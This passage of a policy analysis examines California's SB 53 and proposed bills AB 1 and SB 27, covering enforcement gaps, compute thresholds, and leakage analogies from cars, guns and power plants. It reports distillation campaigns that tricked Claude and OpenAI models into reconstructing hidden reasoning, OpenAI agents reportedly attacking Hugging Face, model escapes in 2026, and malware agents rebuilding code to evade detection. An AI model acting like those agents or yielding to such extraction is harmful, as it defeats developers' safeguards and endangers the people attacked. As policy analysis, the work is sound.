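A law can affect what companies do before anyone pays a fine. Before 2026, a laboratory that didn't want to be caught breaking a safety promise could decline to make one. SB 53 removed that option for large developers by requiring them to publish a framework and follow it. Both of the Midas Project's complaints relied on that requirement. Without it, the missing risk tiers would have embarrassed OpenAI, but the group could not have alleged that OpenAI violated a duty to follow its own framework.

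SB 53's ban on false statements is probably its most useful enforcement tool. A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was in good faith and reasonable. OpenAI has twice told reporters that it is confident in its compliance with SB 53. If its internal records showed that its staff thought otherwise, those statements could themselves be violations. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to ask the safety team what happened before the press office responds to reporters.

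Companies also have more to lose than the fine. A court finding that a developer misled the public could help private plaintiffs, put off business customers and worry investors. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups note in their complaint that Anthropic, for example, filed an amended registration statement with the federal securities regulator on November 10. A company preparing to sell shares has to consider how a state's accusation would affect the sale, which matters more to it than a $1 million fine.

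The case against OpenAI supports this reply only in part. It shows that California will act against a leading laboratory within four months of an accident. But the state could have brought the same claims without SB 53, so the law deserves little credit for the lawsuit. In the formula for total risk, *r* is the fraction by which a law reduces the danger from covered companies. So far, the evidence that SB 53 itself has raised *r* much above zero consists mostly of published documents, along with two accusations that the state has not publicly acted on.

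### Finding a developer that has not come forward

All of these cases involve a company widely known to be at the frontier. A developer that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP without disclosing it would be harder to catch, because no state register would list it.

A training run that large does leave traces. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 of them, the run would take:

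**10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days**

At $2 an hour for each chip, renting the chips would cost about $140 million. The developer's cloud provider, its investors and probably its electricity supplier would know that it was using a lot of computation, but not necessarily for what. The same chips could be training one model above the threshold, training three below it, or answering customers' questions. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect information on customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model. SB 53 has no such rule, so a cloud company that suspects its customer has crossed the threshold doesn't have to tell anyone.

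Officials could also estimate from the finished model how much computation went into it. Outside estimates for Anthropic's models were far off, so such an estimate might justify a subpoena but would not prove a violation.

An employee could tell the state, but SB 53's special protection covers only people who work for a frontier developer, and whether the employer is one depends on the number in dispute. An employee who got that number wrong would have to rely on the general whistleblower law. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, but a secret training run doesn't count as one unless something goes wrong.

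The state may learn of an incident late, because the deadline for reporting it starts only when the developer discovers it. OpenAI, one of the most closely watched companies in the world, says it did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. An obscure developer with worse monitoring could miss an incident altogether.

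## Whether safety rules spread to other developers or drive activity to them

Covered companies can affect developers that no state regulates. If they guard their models well, other laboratories have less to steal or copy. Other developers can use their safety documents as a template, and their incident reports can warn people who need to prepare. But strict rules may also push users or laboratories to places with weaker safeguards. This displacement is the *d* in the formula for total risk.

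### Protecting models from theft

Theft is the fastest way for a dangerous capability to spread beyond a covered company. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, but anyone who stole a closed model's weights on its release day would have the model immediately and could remove its safeguards.

The state laws address theft by requiring large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to follow that description. But each company chooses its own level of protection, and most already had some. CSIS found security measures in nearly all the state, European and voluntary frameworks it compared, and concluded that the state bills that became law were those that mirrored industry practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic strengthened its protection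 of weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. SB 53 took effect seven months later. The law mainly makes it harder for a company to drop such measures quietly.

### The dispute over distillation

A laboratory that can't steal a model may still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which needs only the model's answers. None of the three state laws requires a developer to prevent this. SB 53's security provision covers model weights, which distillation does not use. American companies still try to prevent distillation because a rival that copies their models can undercut their prices.

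In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

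In June Anthropic accused Alibaba as well. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a letter to US lawmakers, counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is an average of at most about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might have, so a company looking at one account at a time could easily miss the campaign.

The totals were much higher by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gives numbers for five of them. The daily averages below assume that the May–July counts cover all 92 days.

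| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

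The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers. Anthropic withholds the full text and returns a coded reference to it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Anthropic also accuses both companies of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, including some with surveillance data from a user whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military.

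OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a similar operation that began in early July. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing normally hidden reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases. Johnson's (2026) *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* reports that OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

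The US government took the companies' side. On September 8, three federal agencies named six Chinese developers that they said had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the charge (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, had said after the June accusation that the real motive was anxiety about losing technological dominance (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). SenseTime was one of the seven laboratories Anthropic accused in September.

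Moonshot's defenders replied more specifically to the White House's accusation that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in a record 15 days, because Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credited K3's performance to original changes in its architecture, according to 李 (2026), a Chinese news report titled *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. The report also notes that Dean Ball, now at OpenAI and a critic of K3's open release, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

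The joke answers the claim about Fable well, but Anthropic's own accusation concerns its older Opus models, which had been available for longer. Most of the other replies dispute whether distillation is wrong or important, but don't challenge the account data. However, that data comes from Anthropic's private logs, and Anthropic competes with every company it accused.

How much distillation shortens the American lead is less clear. A White House memo from April said the copies don't match the originals' full abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Together with Ball's concession, this suggests that Chinese laboratories would still produce strong models without distillation. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that large gains could come from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It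 also found that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even if the exchanges hardly mention those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

If those findings are right, blocking half of a campaign may achieve little, because the other half could be enough. Alibaba reportedly moved to a second pool of accounts soon after Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000. Restricting public access to a model seems to work better. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But no state law requires a company to restrict its best models, and a company that restricts all of them gives up most of the revenue they would bring in.

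### Safety frameworks at Chinese laboratories

A published safety framework can influence other developers even if no law binds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, as Zhang and colleagues report. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so when it did, it made an existing practice mandatory.

Chinese companies have been quicker to endorse this practice than to adopt it. Three of them, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, were among the 20 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Eight of the 20 have not done so, including all three of these. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge to assess models before release and test them throughout their use. A July 2025 update added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" to the pledge,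 which gained five more signatories.

The most detailed Chinese document is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. The structure is close to what SB 53 requires of large developers, but the document is a template for others to adopt and doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

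A Concordia survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and for whether they can copy themselves, but has kept the findings private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies that publish nothing are careless or secretive. Moonshot's account of how it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data shows that a Chinese laboratory can publish safety work without an American law requiring it.

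Chinese developers must also follow their own government's rules. Since August 2023, those offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, which is more than any of the three American states requires. These rules mostly concern political content, discrimination and similar harms, though official guidance now also names weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In November 2025, a government-affiliated institute evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often an amateur could get complete attack code from them.

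Zhang and colleagues want China to go further and require safety frameworks by law. They cite SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice as signs that governments are converging on this approach. State laws could influence foreign rules in this way, but so far the Chinese requirement is only a proposal by researchers. The Chinese pledges and the Shanghai framework all came before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law can't have caused them.

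Competition can also weaken safety norms. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company can't solve a collective problem. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify such a change but doesn't forbid it. If uncovered rivals put enough pressure on covered companies, those companies could lower their own standards to match.

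### Warnings to defenders

Incident reports could reduce harm from uncovered models by giving hospitals, software companies and other laboratories time to prepare. The state laws require the reports but do little to get the warnings to these organizations. California officials may share a report with the federal government and other state agencies, but everyone else has to wait for the yearly summary. If a covered model behaved dangerously in a new way in February 2026, the first public summary would come out eleven months later. By then, open-weight models would probably have caught up with what the covered model could do in February.

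Companies already send faster and more useful warnings voluntarily. Anthropic's September report describes a group, apparently tied to Russian intelligence, that targeted more than 20 organizations. The group's AI agents watched for security products that detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until none did. Defenders who know this can stop relying on fixed lists of known malware. The report also lists domains, network addresses and malware names from several operations so that others can search their systems for them.

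A single operation often uses models from several companies. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps and deceived at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote most of the messages, while models from other providers suggested replies and made pictures. Anthropic told those providers about the operation, as well as Apple and Google, which distribute apps. SB 53 would not have required a report, because fraud on this scale falls far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

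The big American developers also share safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Zhang and colleagues list its members as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Fudan University (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the forum since this spring to coordinate against distillation. A laboratory outside the forum can read what its members publish but doesn't get their private warnings, which the developers with the fewest safety staff probably need the most.

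### Signs of displacement since January 2026

No published evidence appears to show that SB 53 has made a developer leave California or withhold a model there. Nobody seems to have studied the question systematically, and a start-up that quietly chose Texas instead would be hard to detect. But the best-known laboratories have stayed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to release their leading models in the state.

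The most prominent case of blocked access was a federal order. CSIS reports that an export control directive issued on June 12, 2026 barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Such an order gives foreign users an obvious reason to turn to Chinese models. The state laws give them much less reason to switch, because they require documents from companies and don't require them to turn anyone away.

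Users switch models when safeguards get in their way. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distill the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic reports that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu's employees then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". This is the clearest recent example of displacement, but Zhipu's employees moved from one American model to two others, one of them also Anthropic's. Anthropic had also added Fable's safeguards voluntarily.

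The case still points to a weakness in the laws. By one outside guess, Opus 4.6 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, Zhipu switched from a model that was probably covered to another on Anthropic's website that wasn't.

Other users went to great trouble to avoid switching. Anthropic describes Chinese researchers, criminals and state hackers who reached Claude through resellers, stolen keys and false identities, though they could have downloaded a free model that nobody monitors. Some state-linked biology researchers did use "multi-model fallback", which apparently means sending a request to a second model if the first refuses. Still, the cases show that many determined users found open-weight models a poor enough substitute to risk being caught. Anthropic can see only the people who came to Claude, so it can't tell how many others went straight to an open-weight model.

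An older study found the same preference after Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around the block rose sharply.

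### What cars, guns and power plants suggest

With so little evidence about AI, older cases offer a better idea of when state rules spread and when activity escapes them.

**Car emissions.** Federal law lets California set its own pollution limits for new cars, with federal permission, and has let other states copy them since 1977. By 2024, 17 states had adopted at least some of these limits. Those states and California accounted for roughly 40% of the country's new car sales. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) found that air pollution per mile from new American vehicles had fallen by more than 99% since 1967. Using several comparisons across half a century of data, the paper attributed most of the fall to exhaust standards, both federal and Californian.

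California's car emissions rules spread because the state is a large market, carmakers prefer not to design two versions of a car, and federal law let other states adopt the same rules. California can also refuse to register a new car that doesn't comply.

But part of the benefit was lost. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations*, simulated the market for new and used cars after 14 states agreed to limit greenhouse gases per mile. Federal fuel economy rules applied to the average of each carmaker's national fleet, so a company that sold cleaner cars in those 14 states could sell less efficient ones elsewhere. In the simulation, increased emissions in other states canceled 70% to 80% of the reduction from new cars.

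Paid AI services share the features that made the car standards spread. A developer that wants Californian customers has to write a framework and gains nothing by writing a different one for Ohio. New York and Illinois copied California's text, much as other states copied its car rules. The state AI laws also have no national average that companies could exploit. The nearest equivalent is the compute threshold, because a company can take great care with its frontier models and less with models just below the threshold.

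American police can ask a federal agency to trace a recovered gun to the shop that first sold it. New York has strict gun laws, and a 2016 report by its attorney general found that 74% of the crime guns recovered there between 2010 and 2015, and 86% of the handguns, had come from other states. Police don't trace every gun, and some owners moved to New York with theirs, so these figures don't measure trafficking exactly.

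*State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (Knight 2013) used gun traces from 2009 to compare flows between pairs of states. Guns tended to move from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and the flow was greater between nearby states. Criminals were also more likely to have guns in states whose neighbors had weak laws.

A rule in the state where guns are bought can reduce the flow of guns to other states. In July 1993, Virginia limited most buyers to one handgun a month. Weil and Knox (1996), in *Effects of Limiting Handgun Purchases on Interstate Transfer of Firearms*, studied guns police recovered in five northeastern states and traced to the Southeast. Virginia was the source of about 35% of those bought before the limit and 16% of those bought after it. Because these figures are shares, some of the drop may be due to traffickers buying guns in Georgia instead.

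Guns reach states that restrict them because they are small, last for decades and cross state lines without inspection. Downloadable model weights do so for the same reasons, but more easily, because distance slows gun trafficking but has no effect on a download. A trafficker also has to buy another gun for each new customer, whereas one set of weights can supply everyone.

Hosted AI services are easier to control, but resellers open thousands of false accounts for banned users, much as "straw buyers" purchase guns for people who can't legally buy them.

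**Carbon markets.** In 2009, ten northeastern states began requiring power plants to buy permits for their carbon dioxide under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. Plants in Pennsylvania, which wasn't a member, could still sell electricity into those states over the shared grid without permits. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy*, compared power plants inside and outside the program before and after it began. Coal plants in the member states ran less, but gas plants in neighboring states ran more, and their added emissions offset about half of the cut. Total emissions still fell because gas is cleaner than coal. In the formula for total risk, *d* would be about 0.5.

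California tried to prevent such leakage by making importers hold permits for the electricity they bring in. Using a model of the wider economy, Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015), in *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Policy*, estimated that without rules on imports, emissions increases elsewhere would offset 45% of California's reduction. The figure fell to 9% if the state counted imports and stopped companies from merely relabeling where their power came from.

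Like electricity, an AI service can be produced anywhere and delivered instantly. The state laws aren't limited to laboratories within the state, though, so a company that moves to Nevada but keeps its Californian customers also keeps its duties, at least on paper. This and the low cost of complying may best explain why SB 53 has caused no visible exodus.

| | New cars | Guns | Electricity | Paid AI service | Downloadable weights |
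|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving it across a state line | Substantial | Low, rising with distance | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Check on entry | Registration | None | None in the Northeast; California counts imports | Payment and location checks, which resellers evade | None |
| Can the supplier cut off a user later? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can users make more copies? | No | Rarely | No | No | Yes |

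In the gun and electricity markets, a strict state gains something each time another state tightens its rules, because the remaining sources are farther away or more expensive. It gains much less with open-weight models, because the weights can be copied and everyone who wants to misuse a model can download the most capable one that anyone has released without effective safeguards.

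## What states could do about those they leave out

On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced two bills that would change which developers the state's safety rules cover. Neither bill would give the state more power over a foreign laboratory with no American business. But malicious users also rely on companies that the state can regulate, such as cloud providers, websites that host model weights and sellers of synthetic DNA. Rules for those companies could reduce the danger from open-weight models, whoever trained them.

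### AB 1 and a lower threshold

The bills follow *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report resulting from Newsom's September order. California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, and the state published it on November 18. According to the Governor of California's summary, the report recommends that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would cover a two-person start-up as well as OpenAI. Both bills are much narrower and still rely on a compute threshold, though Mowshowitz writes that they carry out the report's recommendations and in places go further.

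AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz. It would also change the definition of a large frontier developer to one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. A laboratory that spends this much but has no customers, which SB 53 treats as small, would therefore have all the duties of a large developer.

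Those duties would also become heavier. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk, and the definition of an incident would expand to include the escapes of summer 2026. They would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and again before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside each large developer. Newsweek reports that Cal OES could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. CSIS, whose analysis ran through June 2026, found that shutdown powers had lost support since SB 1047, but the Hugging Face break-in a month later seems to have revived them.

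Based on CSIS estimates from May, the lower threshold would raise the number of frontier models from three to about eighteen. Many of the added models probably come from companies that the laws already cover, such as Anthropic, so the number of covered developers would grow much less. Covering the added models would still be a gain, because these companies can currently release very capable models without publishing a risk assessment.

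The gain is smaller for open-weight models. DeepSeek has published the figures needed to estimate the computation used for V3, the model on which it built R1. With 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion word fragments of training text, the usual rule of thumb gives:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

That is a third of AB 1's threshold, and R1's later training probably added too little to close the gap, so AB 1 would have missed the developer that trade groups cited as proof that small laboratories can match large ones. The same method gives about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen2.5-Coder, the model used by the malware that Ukraine reported. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could fall above or below the threshold. If it uses a tenth of its 320 billion parameters at each step, the first stage of training would need about 52 trillion fragments to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is more than most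 developers have reported using.

The new threshold would also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. On the sixfold estimate, it would stay useful only about 15 months longer than the old one. Most of that time will have passed before it applies if AB 1 passes in 2027 and takes effect in January 2028, as an ordinary California bill would.

### Whether 10^25 FLOP sweeps in start-ups

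David Sacks objected to the same threshold in October 2026, when it appeared in a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, a tenth of the price of a run at 10^26. Many start-ups can raise that much. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same run will cost $3.5 million in four years, which thousands of companies could afford, while the models it produces will fall further behind the frontier.

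The objection is weaker against AB 1, because its strictest duties, such as embedded evaluators, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year. A start-up that spends $14 million on its final training run and another $30 million on experiments and staff would be far below that threshold. But it would apparently still have to assess its model for catastrophic risk, which SB 53 doesn't require of small developers. If a basic assessment cost $500,000, it would add about 3.6% to the price of the training run. That expense is tolerable if the model might help someone build a weapon, but wasteful if it is plainly too weak to do so.

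Lawmakers could reduce the waste by letting the paperwork threshold rise while keeping a short, cheap test of dangerous abilities for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Only models whose results raised concern would need a full assessment. This is close to the suggestion by Newsom's first expert group to use compute thresholds as an initial filter.

### SB 27 and the ways around it

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is aimed at the few developers that spend the most. Work that the bill stops them from doing might move to developers it doesn't cover.

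SB 27 would restrict any "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main limits, which would begin on April 1, 2027. The first is a cap on the share of its computation that a developer may use for frontier research. The second is a waiting period after the developer last changes a frontier model's weights. During the wait, the developer could train the model further, test it, use it for safety and security work and sell access to it, but couldn't use it to automate research on better models. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. It would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to take effect by April.

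Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and have advised one of SB 27's sponsors. They support the bill because, on an optimistic view, it might slow AI development by about a year. Their main objection is that both limits apply only to models above 10^25 FLOP. A company could train a new model just below the threshold and use it for research immediately. They think such a model could already outperform the older, larger models that the company could use after waiting several months.

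Whether they are right depends on how fast training methods improve. The new model would match an older one that used more computation by this factor:

**factor = (yearly efficiency gain)^(months of waiting ÷ 12)**

If training efficiency rises sixfold a year, it rises by a factor of about 1.8 during a four-month wait. A new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then match a four-month-old model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but not one trained with 10^26. If efficiency rises 60-fold a year and the wait is six months, the factor is nearly 8. The loophole is therefore serious if efficiency rises very fast or if the best older models are not far above the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure that many of its 2026 models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP makes the second possibility more likely. Distillation would widen the loophole. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the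 exemption.

A very large developer could also get around the limits through start-ups. They could use its newest model for AI research without waiting, and their work wouldn't count toward its cap. The developer might then obtain the results through a purchase, a license or a new hire. A company might also avoid the bill altogether by keeping its spending on models above 10^25 FLOP below $1 billion. If it spent $1.5 billion on research but attributed $700 million of that to smaller models, it would apparently be exempt.

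Catching such maneuvers would be hard at first. The bill would make very large developers publish monthly reports on how they use their computation, but it wouldn't require independent verification until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Each developer could also choose its own method of measuring computation. Fines for each day of each violation could reach the greater of $1 million or a share of global revenue, though the bill leaves that share blank as well.

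Slowing the leaders could also shorten their lead over developers whom no state can slow. Suppose the best open-weight models are six months behind and the limits cut the leading laboratories' progress to three quarters of its current pace. After a year, the leaders would have made nine months' worth of progress. If the others had made twelve, they would be three months behind instead of six. The gap would shrink less if the followers depend on copying the leaders, since they would have less to copy. A shorter lead gives people who mainly fear misuse reason to worry, while those who mainly fear an accident inside a leading laboratory may accept it because the slowdown happens where they think the danger is. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the December package goes further by including a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

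None of this is law yet. The session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation that month (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

### Naming a dangerous model whatever its size

A state could let an official designate a model as dangerous, as the European Union already can. The official would cite test results or an incident, give the developer a chance to reply, and impose the same duties that apply to developers of frontier models. This would cover distilled models and small models that are good at hacking. It would also cover specialized tools, such as the drug-design system that produced thousands of potential chemical agents, if the law weren't limited to general-purpose models.

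States already use a similar power over drugs. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly so that it no longer matches the legal description, much as a developer can train a dangerous model that stays under a threshold. Florida therefore lets its attorney general ban a new substance by emergency rule, without waiting for the legislature. In August 2025, the attorney general used this power to ban concentrated 7-hydroxymitragynine, an opioid-like compound found in the kratom plant.

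The shutdown power in the November report comes close to this. It would let officials stop AI systems "they deem dangerous", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). But AB 1 applies to companies that train frontier models, so its emergency orders probably wouldn't cover a developer that uses less than 10^25 FLOP to train its models.

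The state would need people who can test models well, and it would have to act fast, because a designation can't recall a model's weights once they are published. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after releasing the model.

A state could gain time by requiring developers to give notice, perhaps 60 days, before they publish the weights of a highly capable model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in Britain's rules. A notice rule would bind American publishers such as Amazon and perhaps foreign ones that sell services in the state. Publishers could challenge the rule under the First Amendment, since courts have sometimes treated computer code as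 speech and haven't settled whether model weights count as speech.

Even when a developer ignores a designation, others can use it to see which models to be careful with. A cloud company or a hospital can't evaluate every model on the internet, but it can check a list of designated models.

### Companies that rent out computing power

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have regulated cloud companies as well as developers. Its cloud rules would have applied to anyone running a linked cluster of machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer bought enough computation to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computation for. The operator would also have had to judge whether the customer meant to train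 such a model, and be able to shut off the machines the customer was using.

Such checks would help a state find a developer that hasn't come forward. But SB 1047 would have required them only for clusters of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips or more. It would have missed a cluster of 30,000, which is enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in a few months. A lower threshold would cover such clusters without adding much work, since few customers rent thousands of chips at once. The checks would still miss developers that own their chips or rent them abroad.

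Someone who only wants to use a model needs far less computing power. GLM-5.3's weights fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s, which costs $16 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. Cloud companies can't investigate every customer who rents such a server, and most of those customers are doing something ordinary.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes expanding risk-based "know your customer" measures, named after the identity checks that banks perform. As a large cloud company, Microsoft would have to carry out such checks itself. A risk-based rule might require little of most customers and more of those who want a designated model or show signs of misuse.

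Inference providers, the companies that run models for others and return the answers, may be a more useful target for regulation. Unlike businesses that only rent out servers, they handle each request and could look for attacks. The malware in Ukraine sent its requests to a model hosted online, so a provider required to monitor requests might have detected it while it was in use. Monitoring would reduce privacy, because someone would have to inspect customers' requests. Attackers who noticed the monitoring could also avoid it by running the model themselves.

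### Sites that host weights

Most people who download an open-weight model get it from a few large sites. A state could require those sites to remove designated models, or to ask users to identify themselves before downloading them. New York has an advantage because Hugging Face, one of these sites, has its headquarters there.

New Jersey has tried something similar with guns. Since 2018 the state has made it a crime to distribute digital instructions for 3D-printing a gun to people in the state who aren't registered or licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, has spent years fighting the law in court, and people can still find the files elsewhere. California has put a different duty on distributors by requiring app stores and operating systems to pass a user's age range to apps from January 2027.

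Removing a model from the internet is hard. A site can recognize an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but fine-tuning the model or compressing its weights changes the fingerprint. People can also share the files directly with one another, as they do with pirated films. Federal law protects websites from most state liability for what their users post, though it is unclear whether courts would apply that protection to model weights.

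The duty would still keep casual users from getting a dangerous model and make versions with their safeguards removed harder to find. Researchers and companies that use the model to find flaws in their own systems would also lose convenient access, unless the hosting site could approve them. A state that gives hosts this duty should therefore limit it to models that add a serious danger beyond what older downloadable models already allow.

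### Businesses that deploy models

Several states already regulate AI regardless of who trained the model or how large it is. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids anyone doing business in the state from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Fines reach $200,000 for a violation that a company can't correct. California's SB 243 requires anyone who operates a companion chatbot to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, even if the operator built the chatbot on a free Chinese model.

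These laws show that a state can cover small companies and foreign models through the businesses that bring them to its residents, but they do little about catastrophic risk. The Texas law depends on intent, so a laboratory that carelessly publishes a dangerous model doesn't break it.

A state could apply the same approach to the riskiest uses. It might bar a power company or a biology laboratory from giving an AI agent control of equipment unless someone had assessed the model for dangerous behavior and published the results. Foreign developers that wanted these customers would then have a commercial reason to publish an assessment, and the state would not need to sue them. The rule should stay narrow, because a general duty on deployers could reach a shop that places job ads online, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned about the Texas bill HB 1709. It would also not stop criminals, who would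 ignore the requirement.

### Users, and the people they might harm

Malicious users already break the law. California punishes unauthorized access to computers, and since 2017 it has specifically outlawed planting ransomware. Anyone in the state who makes or possesses a weapon of mass destruction without authority faces up to 12 years in prison, even if nobody gets hurt. These laws apply whatever model the person used. Making it a separate crime to use AI in an attack would add little, apart from longer sentences, because the difficulty is finding and arresting the attacker.

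Civil liability can apply to careless developers and users. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This includes someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells the result, even though SB 53 probably doesn't cover people who modify models. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may not have enough money to pay. If a start-up with $20 million in assets contributes to $1 billion of damage, its assets can cover at most 2% of the losses. A state could require insurance, but insurers have little past experience to help them price coverage for a catastrophe.

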